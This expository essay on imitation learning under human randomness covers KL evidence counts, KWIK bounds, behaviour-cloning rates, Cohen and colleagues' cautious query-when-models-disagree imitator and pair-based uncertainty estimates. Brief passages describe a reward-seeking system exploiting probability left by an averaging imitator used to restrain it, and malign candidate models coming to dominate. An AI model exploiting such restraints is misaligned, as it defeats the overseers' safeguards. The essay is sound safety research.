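Suppose an imitator is comparing two candidate policies, P and Q, and P is the true one. Each action it sees changes the logarithm of the odds by ln [P(a)/Q(a)], so the average change per action is the KL divergence, KL(P‖Q). With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Suppose the person goes left half the time and the rival policy puts the chance of "left" at 50% + ε. Then

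KL = ½ ln [0.5/(0.5 + ε)] + ½ ln [0.5/(0.5 − ε)] = −½ ln(1 − 4ε²) ≈ 2ε².

The evidence is small because what "left" and "right" contribute nearly cancels out. Each "left" favours the rival policy a little, and each "right" favours the true policy by slightly more. Halving the gap between the two policies cuts the evidence to a quarter.

If the imitator starts with even odds, the log odds must rise by ln 100, or 4.6 nats, to reach 100 to 1. Dividing 4.6 by the KL divergence gives the average number of actions needed. The table's last two columns describe the next action when the imitator still thinks both policies are equally likely.

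| True chance of "left" | Rival's chance | Evidence per action (nats) | Actions to reach 100 to 1 | Entropy (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1.76 | 3 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.105 | 44 | 0.29 | 0.052 |
| 100% | 99% | 0.010 | 460 | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.020 | 226 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| 50% | 51% | 0.0002 | 23,000 | 0.9999 | 0.00007 |

If a person is perfectly consistent, it takes about 460 actions to detect a gap of one percentage point between their policy and a rival policy. It takes 50 times as many if they choose evenly between two options, because for a gap of ε, each action then provides about 2ε² of evidence instead of about ε. When the rival policy is the consistent one, the evidence can come from a single action. If the person goes right 1% of the time and the rival policy gives that zero probability, the first "right" refutes the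 rival, which happens on average at the hundredth action.

The fourth column gives averages on the logarithmic scale, and individual runs vary widely. After 226 choices by an evenly random person, there is still about a 6% chance that the odds favour the 60–40 policy. The imitator needs about 640 choices to have a 95% chance of reaching odds of 100 to 1.

### Why one-step measures mislead

The fourth row shows that entropy can greatly overstate how much the imitator would learn from an answer. The next action has 0.993 bits of entropy but an information gain of only 0.007 bits, so over 99% of the unpredictability would remain even if the imitator knew the right policy. The third row has a similar information gain, but its entropy is 22 times lower. With an entropy threshold of 0.5 bits, the imitator would ask at every visit in the fourth row and never in the third.

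Information gain has its own weakness here. With the 0.1-bit threshold that worked well at the two obstacles, the imitator would never ask whether the person is 50–50 or 60–40, even though it cannot tell which is right. A threshold of 0.005 bits would get it to ask, but the gain shrinks as the imitator leans towards one policy, so it would stop asking once it was about 78% sure.

The calculation values only one answer at a time, but a batch of 226 answers would supply about three-quarters of the one bit needed to settle the matter. Whether the batch is worth the person's time depends on what the imitator would do with it, and someone who only wants the robot to get past a post has no use for it.

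### Learning the bias of a coin

So far the imitator has had just two candidates. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, considered a learner that must estimate an unknown probability. In each situation, the learner either makes a prediction or says "I don't know", in which case it sees an outcome. Every prediction must be within ε of the truth, and the chance of any failure during the whole run must be at most δ. The aim is to limit how often the learner says "I don't know", even if an adversary picks the situations.

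Their simplest noisy example is a coin with an unknown chance of heads. If the learner could see that chance directly, it would need to ask once. Since it sees only heads or tails, it says "I don't know" for the first T tosses and then predicts the observed share of heads. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, limits the chance of an error larger than ε to 2e^(−2ε²T). Setting this equal to δ gives

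T = (1/(2ε²)) ln(2/δ).

The exponent contains the same 2ε² per toss as the KL divergence, so the two imply similar numbers of tosses. With δ at 1%, the learner needs 265 tosses to get within 10 percentage points, 1,060 to get within 5, and about 26,500 to get within 1.

Unlike an entropy trigger, this rule eventually lets the learner stop querying. After 265 tosses of a fair coin, the learner can estimate the chance of heads at about 50% and stop, although the next toss is as unpredictable as the first. The formula assumes independent tosses, so it doesn't cover a person who alternates between left and right.

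The formula also requires more answers than necessary from a consistent person, because it allows for the worst case. If the person goes right at least 10% of the time, the chance of seeing 44 "lefts" in a row is below 1%. A learner that took this into account could stop after 44 answers instead of 265.

The number of answers needed grows with the number of situations. Li, Littman and Walsh run a separate learner in each situation and divide the permitted chance of failure among the learners. A job with 20 situations, accuracy to within 10 points and a 1% chance of any failure would take about 8,300 answers. If the learner could assume the person was perfectly consistent, it would need only 20, one for each situation.

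Noise also makes learning harder for a learner that can generalise between situations. To learn a linear function with *d* unknown weights, it needs *d* exact answers, but the best bound the paper cites for noisy answers grows as d³/ε⁴, ignoring logarithms. The paper left open whether any general method could turn a learner for exact answers into one that works with noisy ones.

### Is a random person costlier to imitate?

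These counts measure how hard it is to learn the person's probabilities, but an imitator may only need to do the job as well as the person does. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed how many demonstrations this takes when the imitator picks the candidate policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. The person's policy must be among the candidates, but it need not be optimal.

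Let n be the number of demonstrated episodes, |Π| the number of candidate policies and R the largest possible total reward per episode. If the person is deterministic, then with probability at least 1 − δ the imitator's expected reward falls short of the person's by at most

8R ln(2|Π|/δ)/n.

If the person is random, the bound becomes, up to constant factors,

√(σ² ln(|Π|/δ)/n) + R ln(n) ln(|Π|/δ)/n.

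When σ² is above zero, the first term dominates as n grows, so cutting the shortfall to a tenth takes 100 times as many demonstrations, compared with ten times as many for a deterministic person.

The difference arises because an error of a given size is easier to detect when the person is consistent. Foster and colleagues first show that the squared Hellinger distance (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the imitator's episodes and the person's falls as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. For a single choice, if the person always picks the same action and the imitator errs with probability ε, the squared distance is about ε, so ε also falls as 1/n. If the person chooses evenly among the actions and the imitator's probability is off by ε, the squared distance is only about ε², so ε falls as 1/√n.

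But σ² measures how much the person's varied choices affect the expected reward, not how unpredictable those choices are. At each step, Foster and colleagues compare the future reward expected after the person's chosen action with the average over all the actions the person might have chosen. They square the differences, average them over the person's behaviour and add them up over the episode. Suppose an episode has one decision between two sides, where one earns a reward of 1 and the other earns nothing. A person who picks evenly has a σ² of 0.25, and one who picks the better side 90% of the time has 0.09. If both sides earn the same, σ² is zero and the slow term disappears, even if the person picks evenly and the choice has a full bit of entropy.

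When σ² isn't zero, no learner can avoid the slow rate in general. Foster and colleagues construct cases with two candidate policies, two actions and three states in which any imitator has at least a one in eight chance of a shortfall proportional to √(σ²/n). This holds even if the imitator can ask the person what to do in situations it reaches itself. In the worst case, with a reward of up to 1 at each of H steps, learning from a person who acts randomly takes on the order of H² demonstrations, compared with on the order of H for a deterministic person if the imitator uses the same rules throughout the episode.

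Questions can still help in particular cases. Foster and colleagues describe a two-step task in which the person's first action is random in a complicated way, but recovering at the second step is easy to learn. An imitator that learns only from recorded episodes, and must choose one of the candidate policies, has to learn the complicated first step. An imitator that can ask questions ignores that step and learns the recovery from only a few episodes. The example is contrived, as they acknowledge, but it shows that an imitator can sometimes do better by asking about what comes after a random choice than about the choice itself.

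### An average that hides the cost

An earlier result seems to contradict the slow rate. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, studied the tabular case, where there is a finite list of situations and the imitator learns each one separately. Their imitator copies the observed frequency of each action in every situation it has seen, and picks at random in the others. With |S| situations, H steps and N demonstrations, its expected shortfall is at most on the order of

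|S|H² ln(N)/N,

even if the person is random. The number of possible actions doesn't matter.

The word "expected" explains most of the difference. Suppose a person makes a single decision, where left earns 1 and right earns 0, and goes left half the time. An imitator trained on 100 demonstrations typically goes left 5 percentage points too often or too rarely, so its average reward is 0.05 above or below the person's. Across many imitators, each trained on its own 100 demonstrations, these errors cancel and the average shortfall is zero. With 10,000 demonstrations, an imitator's average reward typically differs from the person's by 0.005.

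Rajaraman and colleagues bound the imitator's average shortfall over many possible sets of demonstrations. Foster and colleagues instead bound the shortfall of one imitator with a stated confidence, which would matter more to someone deploying a single robot. They show that this kind of bound cannot achieve a 1/n rate with even constant probability in the tabular case. They also think the fast rate for the average depends on having a small table of situations and actions, and is unlikely to carry over to general classes of policies.

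Rajaraman and colleagues make clear that copying the person's action probabilities is still slow. Even with one situation, the distance between the observed frequencies and the true probabilities falls only as √(|A|/N), where |A| is the number of actions and N is the number of demonstrations. They measure this distance by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of actions. With 100 demonstrations from a person who is equally likely to choose each action, the distance averages about 4% for two actions and 15% for 16.

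### Between the fast and slow rates

Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, connect the two rates with a bound that depends on variance. Their imitator looks for a reward function that separates its behaviour from the person's, then improves itself under that function. It also practises in the environment without seeing the true reward. If the total reward per episode is at most 1, the number of demonstrations it needs for a shortfall of ε grows as

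v/ε² + 1/ε,

apart from a factor for the number of candidate reward functions and other logarithms. Here v is the variance in the total reward of the person's episodes. For a shortfall of 0.01, the expression is 100 when v is zero, 200 when v is 0.01 and 2,600 when v is 0.25. Randomness starts to dominate the cost once the variance exceeds the shortfall that the designer will accept.

Free choices worsen this bound more than they worsen the one for copying recorded actions. Li, Zhou and Zhang take the largest variance under any candidate reward function, because the imitator doesn't know which is correct. Passing a post on either side therefore adds variance if some candidate rewards only one side. Chance events in the environment also add variance, even if the person is perfectly consistent. A method that copies actions can ignore these events, so it keeps the fast rate when the person is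 consistent, even if the environment is unpredictable.

The paper's comparison table lists the Rajaraman result as applying only to deterministic experts, although the original theorem also covers random ones. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) classify it correctly in a later comparison in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*. It is the only result in that comparison that bounds the expected shortfall. Their own 1/N rate for random experts holds with high probability, but it applies to a different objective, which adds penalties on the reward function and on how far the policy departs from a reference policy. They note that this rate does not contradict the lower bounds for ordinary imitation.

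### Matching the reward or the probabilities

When all the options are equally good, as they were for Syed and Schapire's optimal expert, an imitator can match the person's reward without learning how often the person picks each one. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies this for questions with many correct answers. If every demonstrated answer is optimal, an imitator that picks the most likely candidate policy has a shortfall of at most 6 ln(2|Π|/δ)/m after m demonstrations, where |Π| is the number of candidates and δ is the chance of failure. This holds even if the person chooses among the correct answers at random. Without the assumption of optimality, the bound is the square root of the same expression. With a million candidates and a 1% chance of failure, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most one percentage point takes about 11,500 demonstrations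 in the first case and 1.15 million in the second.

Joshi and colleagues also give a method that doesn't model the person's choices at all. Its candidates are rules about which answers are correct, each with a weight of 1 at the start. In each round, the imitator:

1. gives the answer that has the most total weight behind it
2. sees one correct answer from the person, which may differ from its own
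3. discards every rule that counts the person's answer as wrong
4. doubles the weight of every remaining rule that counts its own answer as wrong.

The total weight never rises, because the rules that step 4 doubles together had no more weight than those that step 3 discards. The true rule's weight doubles with each mistake but can't exceed the total, so with a million rules the imitator can make at most 19 mistakes, however the person chooses among correct answers. The number of questions has no such limit, because the person gives an answer in every round.

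In the extreme case where every answer is correct and the imitator knows it, the imitator needs no demonstrations to match the person's reward. But Joshi and colleagues show that no number of demonstrations is enough to match the person's probabilities if there are infinitely many separate questions and the person can have different habits in each.

Choices between equally good actions can still make imitation harder when data are scarce. In *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning*, Morin, Byeon and colleagues (2026) trained imitators on demonstrations from three experts crossing an empty 20-by-20 grid between opposite corners. The experts moved only right or down, so every route was equally short, but they differed in how randomly they chose between the two moves. With few demonstrations, behavioural cloning earned less reward when the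 expert was more random.

Morin and colleagues attribute this to the randomness of the actions, but coverage may also have contributed. An expert who always goes right first passes through only 39 cells, while a random one can reach all 400, which leaves fewer examples per cell. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

At the travel agency, the imitator does have to match the agent's probabilities, or it loses its clients. But small errors can go unnoticed for a long time, because the client has to work with the same weak evidence as the imitator. Suppose the agent's four yes-or-no answers are independent, and the imitator copies the frequencies it saw over N evenings. Its errors give the client about 2/N nats of evidence per evening on average. Even a client who knew both the agent's probabilities and the imitator's would need about 2.3N evenings to reach odds of 100 to 1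 that the agent had stopped choosing. After watching for 1,000 evenings, the imitator could typically work for about 2,300 more before such a client reached those odds.

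## Does asking only when plausible models disagree solve the problem?

The travel agent's imitator has to learn her probabilities and then stop asking, even though her next recommendation remains just as unpredictable. Cohen and colleagues designed an imitator that can do both. Each of its candidate policies assigns a probability to every action, so it can describe a person who chooses at random. The imitator asks only to the extent that plausible candidates disagree about these probabilities.

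### The lowest plausible probability

The imitator starts with a list of candidates, each with a prior probability, or weight. At each decision it does the following:

1. It ranks the candidates by their current weight.
2. It treats a candidate as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that candidate and all those ranked above it. The designer chooses α, which is a very small number.
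3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any plausible candidate gives, and takes the action with that probability.
4. The lowest probabilities add up to 1 or less. With the leftover probability, it queries the person, who chooses the action.
5. After a query, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Its own actions leave the weights unchanged.

If every plausible candidate gives "left" and "right" 50% each, the lowest probabilities for the two actions sum to 1 and the imitator never asks. If one candidate predicts 50–50 and another 60–40, the lowest probabilities are 0.5 for "left" and 0.4 for "right", so it asks with the remaining probability of 0.1. If one predicts "always left" and another "always right", both lowest probabilities are zero and it always asks. The probability of asking therefore depends on how much the candidates disagree, regardless of how random they predict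 the person to be. Unlike a trigger with a 0.1-bit threshold on information gain, this imitator keeps asking in the 50–50 versus 60–40 case until the answers show which candidate is right.

Taking the lowest probability instead of the average also makes the imitator cautious. Suppose a candidate with 1% of the weight predicts that the person will now do something catastrophic. An imitator that averages the candidates could do it with a probability of 1%, but one that takes the lowest probability will not do it unaided as long as one plausible candidate rules it out. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why averaging is risky. In a new situation, an averaging imitator has too little data to rule out many actions that the person would never take. If designers use it to restrain a second system that pursues reward, that system can exploit the probability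 that remains on those actions.

As long as the true policy is among the plausible candidates, the imitator never takes an action on its own more often than the person would. The person's answers to queries can make the action's total frequency slightly higher. In the example with 50–50 and 60–40, if the person is really 50–50, "left" happens 55% of the time, with 50% from the imitator's own choices and 5% from the person's answers. In general, an action is at most 1 + θ times as likely as it would be with the person acting alone, where θ is the query probability.

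### Why the theorem counts cubes

Cohen and colleagues prove that θ tends to zero. If θₜ is the query probability at step t, then

expected sum of θₜ³ over all steps ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of actions and w is the prior weight of the true policy. A second theorem says that the true policy stays plausible forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. Each result would be trivial alone, because an imitator that never asked would satisfy the first and one that treated every candidate as plausible would satisfy the second.

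The cube looks odd, but a simple case shows where it comes from. Suppose the person is 50–50 and the only rival candidate differs by ε. The imitator asks with probability ε, and each answer provides about 2ε² nats of evidence against the rival. If the two start with equal weights, discarding the rival takes about ln(1/α) nats, which means

ln(1/α)/(2ε²) queries, spread over ln(1/α)/(2ε³) visits.

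Each visit adds ε³ to the sum of cubes, so the total is ln(1/α)/2, whatever ε is. The table uses α = 10⁻¹⁴, so ln(1/α) is about 32.

| Gap between candidates | Visits | Queries | Sum of squared query probabilities | Sum of cubed query probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16,000 | 1,600 | 160 | 16 |
| 0.01 | 16 million | 160,000 | 1,600 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 16 billion | 16 million | 16,000 | 16 |

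Neither the number of queries nor the sum of squares has an upper limit that holds for every gap. The cube is the lowest whole power whose sum has one. The general proof follows the same logic. If the imitator saw every action, the expected sum of its squared disagreements would be finite. But it sees an action only when it asks, which it does with probability θ, and this extra factor of θ turns θ² into θ³.

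The theorem allows infinitely many queries, but it implies that the expected number in the first t steps grows no faster than t^(2/3), so the share of decisions that involve a query tends to zero. In the simple case above, the queries stop altogether. Once the imitator discards the rival model, it has no reason to ask, and because only answers change the weights, it never reconsiders that model.

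### The travel agency, simulated

Cohen and colleagues tried the imitator on a simulated travel agency with three clients. At each step, the first client wants a restaurant with probability 1/4, and the other two with probability 1/16 each. Each of the agent's four answers for a client is "yes" with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which makes 3¹², or 531,441, candidate policies. A client quits when the recommendations so far are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of four probabilities as under the right one.

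In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, with α at 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator queried the agent an average of 487 times per run (± 53), and no client quit. The clients would have asked for about 12,300 recommendations in that time, so the agent handled around 4% of them. A 0.5-bit entropy trigger would have sent her every request from any client for whom at least one answer varied.

Small doubts can make the imitator very cautious. After 1,000 steps of one run, it was deciding how often to recommend a particular combination to the second client. The candidate with the most weight gave the combination a probability of 2/9. Another candidate gave it 1/9 and had only about one four-millionth as much weight, still far above α. The imitator therefore used 1/9 and left the rest to the leftover probability.

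A rough calculation comes close to the measured number of queries. If the true chance of "yes" is 1/3, each "no" doubles the odds against a candidate in which that chance is 2/3, and each "yes" halves them. "No" comes up twice as often, so an answer provides 1/3 of a bit on average. An α of 10⁻¹⁴ requires 46.5 bits, or about 140 answers per client and 420 for all three. The measured figure is higher partly because the imitator learns a client's four probabilities at the same time and keeps asking until it has learned the slowest one. If each probability is equally likely to be 1/3, 2/3 or 1, accounting for this raises the estimate to close to 500.

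The clients also have little reason to quit while the imitator is learning. Suppose the imitator is unsure whether the chance of a "yes" is 1/3 or 2/3. It says "yes" a third of the time, says "no" a third of the time, and asks the person it imitates the rest of the time. If the true chance is 2/3, the client receives "yes" on 5/9 of evenings, which is closer to 2/3 than to 1/3.

The simulation supports the idea of asking only when plausible models disagree. The learner almost stopped asking questions, even though the simulated agent's answers never became more predictable. But the simulated agent always followed one of the candidate policies, so the experiment could not show what happens when a person does something that no candidate describes.

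### When no candidate is right

Giordano (2025), in *Bayesian plug–in estimators and model selection*, gives an example in which a coin is fair, but the only two candidate models put the chance of heads at 45% and 55%. After enough tosses, the learner is almost certain of one of them, and chance determines which, even though both are equally wrong and it might be more sensible to stay undecided. Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, prove the general result. When two models fit equally badly, the first model's weight ends up near 1 in half of all datasets and near 0 in the other half.

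Cohen and colleagues' imitator would behave the same way. With these two candidates and a person who picks a side at random, it asks on one visit in ten. It can discard a candidate only when one side leads by 161 answers, which takes about 26,000 queries (161²) on average. After that, it never asks again and goes left either 45% or 55% of the time.

An error of five percentage points may be harmless, but a cruder list of candidates can produce a much larger error. One such list is the pair of rules from earlier, in which the person goes either left or right, with 10% slips in each case. The table compares these cases, with α at 10⁻¹⁴ and equal starting weights.

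| How the person chooses | Candidates (chance of "left") | Query probability at the start | Average number of queries | Where the imitator ends up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random, 50–50 | 50%, 60% | 0.1 | 1,600 | At 50%, correctly |
| At random, 50–50 | 45%, 55% | 0.1 | 26,000 | At 45% or 55%, by chance |
| At random, 50–50 | 10%, 90% | 0.8 | 225 | At 10% or 90%, by chance |
| Alternates whenever asked | 10%, 90% | 0.8 | No limit | Undecided forever |
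| Alternates whenever asked | 10%, 50%, 90% | 0.8 | 64 | At 50% |

In the third row, disagreement vanishes even though the rule the imitator keeps is wrong. The imitator discards the other rule at odds of more than 10¹⁴ to 1, then goes to the same side on nine visits in ten. The learner that stopped at 95% confidence made the same mistake sooner, so the tiny α delays the error but doesn't prevent it. The tiny α does help the imitator pick the better of the two wrong rules. If the person goes left 60% of the time, the chance of settling on "right" falls from 31% at 95% confidence to about 0.2%.

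Disagreement persists in the fourth row because each "right" cancels the evidence from the "left" before it. After "left", the odds favour the first rule by 9 to 1, and after the following "right" they are even again. Neither rule comes close to being discarded, so the imitator asks on 80% of visits indefinitely. Someone watching the answers would soon see the pattern, but none of the candidate rules takes earlier answers into account.

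The problem in that row has been known in statistics since at least 1966, when Berk showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that the weights need not converge when the model is wrong. The learner's behaviour can make this worse because it determines which data arrive. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) cites a 1991 result that a monopolist with the wrong model of demand can cycle forever.

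With a 50–50 candidate added, as in the last row, the imitator stops asking after about 64 answers. It gets the frequencies right but still misses the alternation, so a longer list of candidates can help even if none is exactly true. If the candidates are one percentage point apart and the truth lies halfway between two of them, choosing between those two takes about 2.6 million queries on average, so in practice the imitator never stops asking. But it asks on only 1% of visits, and its eventual error is half a percentage point.

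Huggins and Miller address the false confidence by recalculating the weights on many random resamples of the data and averaging the results. If the resamples are suitably small compared with the dataset, two equally wrong candidates each end up with a weight near 1/2. These weights represent the evidence more accurately, but they would bring back the original problem. The 45% and 55% candidates would both remain plausible, so the imitator would ask on one visit in ten forever.

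### Can a richer list of candidates fix this?

Cohen and colleagues assume that the list contains the true policy, but they admit this is often unrealistic because a computer model of a person never matches the person exactly. They suggest that if the best approximation on the list rarely causes some bad event, the imitator probably won't cause it often either, but they do not prove this. In theory, the list could contain every program that computes a policy within a time limit, with shorter programs given more weight. This list would include rules with memory, such as alternation, as well as every simple set of probabilities.

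Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, doubts that a long list of candidates is enough. In the comments on *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, he (abramdemski, 2021) imagined a person called Sally with strong opinions about flowers, butter, salt and much else. No candidate predicts all her opinions, so after a while each leading candidate is right about a different one. If butter suddenly becomes important to her, a candidate that predicts only her opinions about flowers loses so much weight that it may drop out. Demski worried that the trustworthy candidates could all drop out by bad luck, leaving a group that agrees on something harmful.

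Cohen replied that over a finite lifetime some trustworthy candidate will do best, and that a small enough α would keep it on the list until it does. He also expected a capable learner to invent new candidates, such as by combining one that understands butter with one that understands flowers. The first reply requires the designer to know in advance how far the best candidate will fall behind. The second is more convincing, because it is what rescued the imitator in the last row of the table.

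### The price of caution

Even when the true policy is on the list, the designer has to choose α without knowing that policy's prior weight. Cohen and colleagues recommend an α a few orders of magnitude below that weight but have no general way to estimate the weight. If all the candidates at the travel agency started with equal weights, the chance of ever dropping the true policy was at most about 1 in 190 million. Raising α to 10⁻⁹ would cut queries by roughly a third, and that chance would still be at most about 1 in 1,900.

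The theorem allows for far more queries than a cautious learner needed in the simulation. With the agency's numbers, its limit on the sum of the cubed query probabilities is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. Each probability is at most 1, so the sum over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768 anyway, and the theorem's limit isn't useful for a run of that length. Making α ten times smaller multiplies the limit by 1,000 but adds only about ten answers per client in the simple calculation.

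Because α has to be below the true policy's weight w, the limit grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴. Going from a thousand equally likely candidates to a million would raise it by a factor of 10¹² or more. Cohen and colleagues note that if a learner averages all its candidates, its error typically grows only with the logarithm of 1/w, and if it uses the single most likely candidate, its error grows with 1/w. They do not know whether their limit can be improved. michaelcohen wrote in his post about the paper that the bounds could probably be much tighter, and asked for help.

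The result behind the imitator's claim to safety is also loose. If an event is unlikely when the person acts, it is also unlikely when the imitator acts, provided the world responds to both in the same way. But the guaranteed upper limit on the event's probability when the imitator acts falls very slowly as the event becomes rarer when the person acts. At the travel agency, this limit would drop below 100% only for events with a chance smaller than one in 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ when the person acts.

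Cohen and colleagues suggest having the person make the first N decisions, so that the result depends less on the prior. If half the candidate policies confidently predict one action and half another, a single decision nearly doubles the true policy's weight, and 20 such decisions raise it about a millionfold. This works poorly in a case like Christiano's, where each decision rules out only one rival policy, and it works slowly when the person's choices are very random.

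### From candidates to trained networks

No one can run this imitator on a realistic list of candidates. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) call it intractable and write that they lack the tools to test their proposal for using it. A practical version would need a manageable number of trained networks to stand in for the plausible candidates, and each network would have to give probabilities for its actions.

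These networks would also have to disagree where the data leave room for doubt. One commenter on michaelcohen's post warned that networks trained in the same way tend to behave alike, probably more so as they get larger. Another suggested training a population of networks from different starting points, with noise added during training, but acknowledged that this would offer no formal guarantees. The five squared-error models show the danger of such agreement, since all of them steered into the post. Using the lowest probability across several models protects the imitator only if at least one of them correctly assigns a low probability to what the person would not do.

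## Can the learner tell randomness from ignorance with one answer per situation?

An imitation learner may not be able to tell from the data alone which of its uncertainties more answers could remove. Suppose a robot passes 1,000 obstacles, no two alike, and a person chooses a side once at each. One person tosses a coin every time. Another tossed all the coins years ago, memorised the results, and now always follows them. Anyone who knew those results could predict the second person perfectly. But both people are equally likely to produce any given record, so no calculation on the record can reveal which of them made it.

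A learner can tell randomness from ignorance only by assuming something about how situations resemble each other. If it assumes that people treat similar obstacles alike, it can count two obstacles of nearly the same width as repeats of one situation, and frequent differences between the person's choices at such obstacles suggest that the person is choosing at random. This assumption can fail. If a person's rule depends on whether the width in millimetres is odd or even, a learner that expects gradual changes will mistake the rule for randomness. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) tested several standard methods on a pattern that varied faster in some places than the methods could follow. Even with plenty of data, an ensemble became confident in wrong predictions in those places.

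Even a perfect prediction does not determine how much of the uncertainty comes from the learner's ignorance and how much from the person's randomness. Bergna, Depeweg and Hernández-Lobato (2026) prove this for bell-shaped predictions in *Decoupled PFNs*. If the variance is 1, then 0.9 might come from ignorance of the action the person intends and 0.1 from an unsteady hand, or the other way round. Every split that adds up to 1 gives the same curve. The entropy split avoids this ambiguity only because the designer supplies the candidate policies and their weights.

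### A second answer to the same question

In *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) use X-rays to show how a second answer per situation helps. Suppose a model gives every scan in some group a 50% chance of showing a bone that needs a cast. The scans may all be ambiguous, or half may clearly show that a cast is needed and half that it isn't, with the model unable to tell which are which. With one doctor's opinion per scan, half the opinions are "cast" in both cases. With two independent opinions per scan, the doctors disagree on half of the ambiguous scans and none of the clear ones.

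The same applies to obstacles. In the table, an imitator cannot tell the obstacles in a group apart and predicts "left" with probability 50% at each one.

| How the person chooses | Two answers agree | Chance of "left" once the imitator has seen one "left" | Variance from ignorance | Variance from the person's randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin at every obstacle | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
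| Goes left 80% of the time at half the obstacles, 20% at the others | 68% | 68% | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Always goes left at half the obstacles, always right at the others | 100% | 100% | 0.25 | 0 |

The total variance is 0.25 in every row, so single answers look the same in all of them. One answer helps to predict another only if the imitator learns something new about the obstacle from it.

To calculate the fourth column, we score "left" as 1 and "right" as 0, subtract the predicted 0.5 from each answer, and multiply the two results. The product is 0.25 when the answers agree and −0.25 when they differ, so it averages 0, 0.09 and 0.25 in the three rows. In general, if the person's true probability at an obstacle is p and the imitator predicts q, the product averages (p − q)², the squared error of the prediction. With only one answer, squaring its difference from q would give (p − q)² + p(1 −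 p) on average, which combines the imitator's error with the person's randomness.

A few pairs are enough when the alternatives are extreme, since one disagreement refutes the fixed rule in the last row. Subtler patterns take more pairs to rule out. If the person tosses a coin, reaching odds of 100 to 1 against the 80–20 pattern takes about 66 pairs on average. Against a 60–40 pattern it takes about 5,800, because the answers would agree 52% of the time instead of 50%. Halving the gap between a pattern's two percentages multiplies the number of pairs needed by about 16. If the imitator can keep asking at one obstacle, halving the gap only quadruples the number of answers needed.

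### Training a model on pairs

Johnson and colleagues turned this idea into a training method. Their model predicts one answer from the situation alone, then a second after seeing the first. They compare this to a student peeking at someone else's answer, which helps only if the student doesn't know the material.

The model needs pairs only during training. Afterwards, an imitator can propose an action *a* and calculate two numbers: p(a), the ordinary probability of the action, and p(a | a), its probability if the person had just given *a* as an answer to the same question. From these it gets

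V = p(a) · [p(a | a) − p(a)] and C = p(a) / p(a | a).

V is the variance from ignorance, as in the table. C is a measure of confidence that equals 1 when peeking makes no difference.

A model is calibrated in the ordinary sense if, when it predicts "left" with probability 50%, the person goes left in half of those situations on average. All three rows of the table meet this standard. A second-order calibrated model also correctly estimates how much the person's true probabilities vary among the situations it cannot tell apart. Johnson and colleagues' main theorem is that a model is second-order calibrated exactly when it is calibrated, in the ordinary sense, at predicting pairs of answers to the same situation. The proof assumes nothing about the person except that the two answers are independent.

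Two guarantees follow for a model that is calibrated on pairs:

- The chance that its probability differs from the person's by √(V/β) or more is at most β. For the model to be within 10 percentage points in at least 95% of cases, a V of 0.0005 is low enough.
- The chance that it picks an action the person would never take is at most 1 − C. In the last row of the table, this limit is 50%, which is exactly how often the imitator would choose a side the person never uses. In the middle row it is 26%, although the true figure is zero because the person uses both sides everywhere.

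Real models are not perfectly calibrated, so for choices between two actions, Johnson and colleagues add a correction that compares the model's estimates with the products of deviations calculated from a separate set of pairs. The corrected limits hold for any model and any pattern of behaviour, but only on average over situations, not for each one. Their illustration used a million pairs.

### What the experiments found

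Johnson and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a collection of small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. The model had to predict what share of people would choose each label. In a harder version, they added extra classes and scrambled the centre of each image. The table compares each method's estimate of its own squared error with the actual error.

| Method | Predicted error | Actual error | Predicted error, harder version | Actual error, harder version |
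|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming that labels are deterministic | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Pair prediction, best version | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The method that assumed deterministic labels counted people's disagreement as its own ignorance, as learners with a deterministic hypothesis class do. The ensemble instead underestimated its ignorance. Its error nearly tripled on the harder version, but its members disagreed no more than before.

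The researchers also trained a language model to respond to requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π" with true statements chosen at random. Many responses are correct, so a low probability for one of them does not mean the model is ignorant. The share of false statements among its responses was usually slightly below 1 − C, as the theorem predicts. But C reached 10,000 or more for some malformed sentences, although it can never exceed 1 in a calibrated model.

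In the third experiment, an imitator learned from expert programs that crossed a frozen lake and always avoided one unsafe patch, whose position changed between episodes. The imitator could see the patch only half the time. Ordinary imitation would make it cross at random when the patch was hidden. Johnson and colleagues trained it on pairs of routes recorded with the patch in the same place, then let it take only routes with C within 0.05 of 1. In their examples, it crossed the lake when it could see the patch and walked around the lake when it couldn't. They present this as a proof of concept and give no failure rate.

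With the Maniformer team's hidden block, two operators who answered while the block stayed in the same place would agree, so the pair method would attribute the robot's uncertainty to ignorance. That is useful for safety, but a trigger based on V would make the robot ask every time, because it would not learn from the answers where the block is. Pairs measure how far the imitator is from the person's behaviour in a given situation, and further answers cannot always reduce that gap.

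### More than two answers

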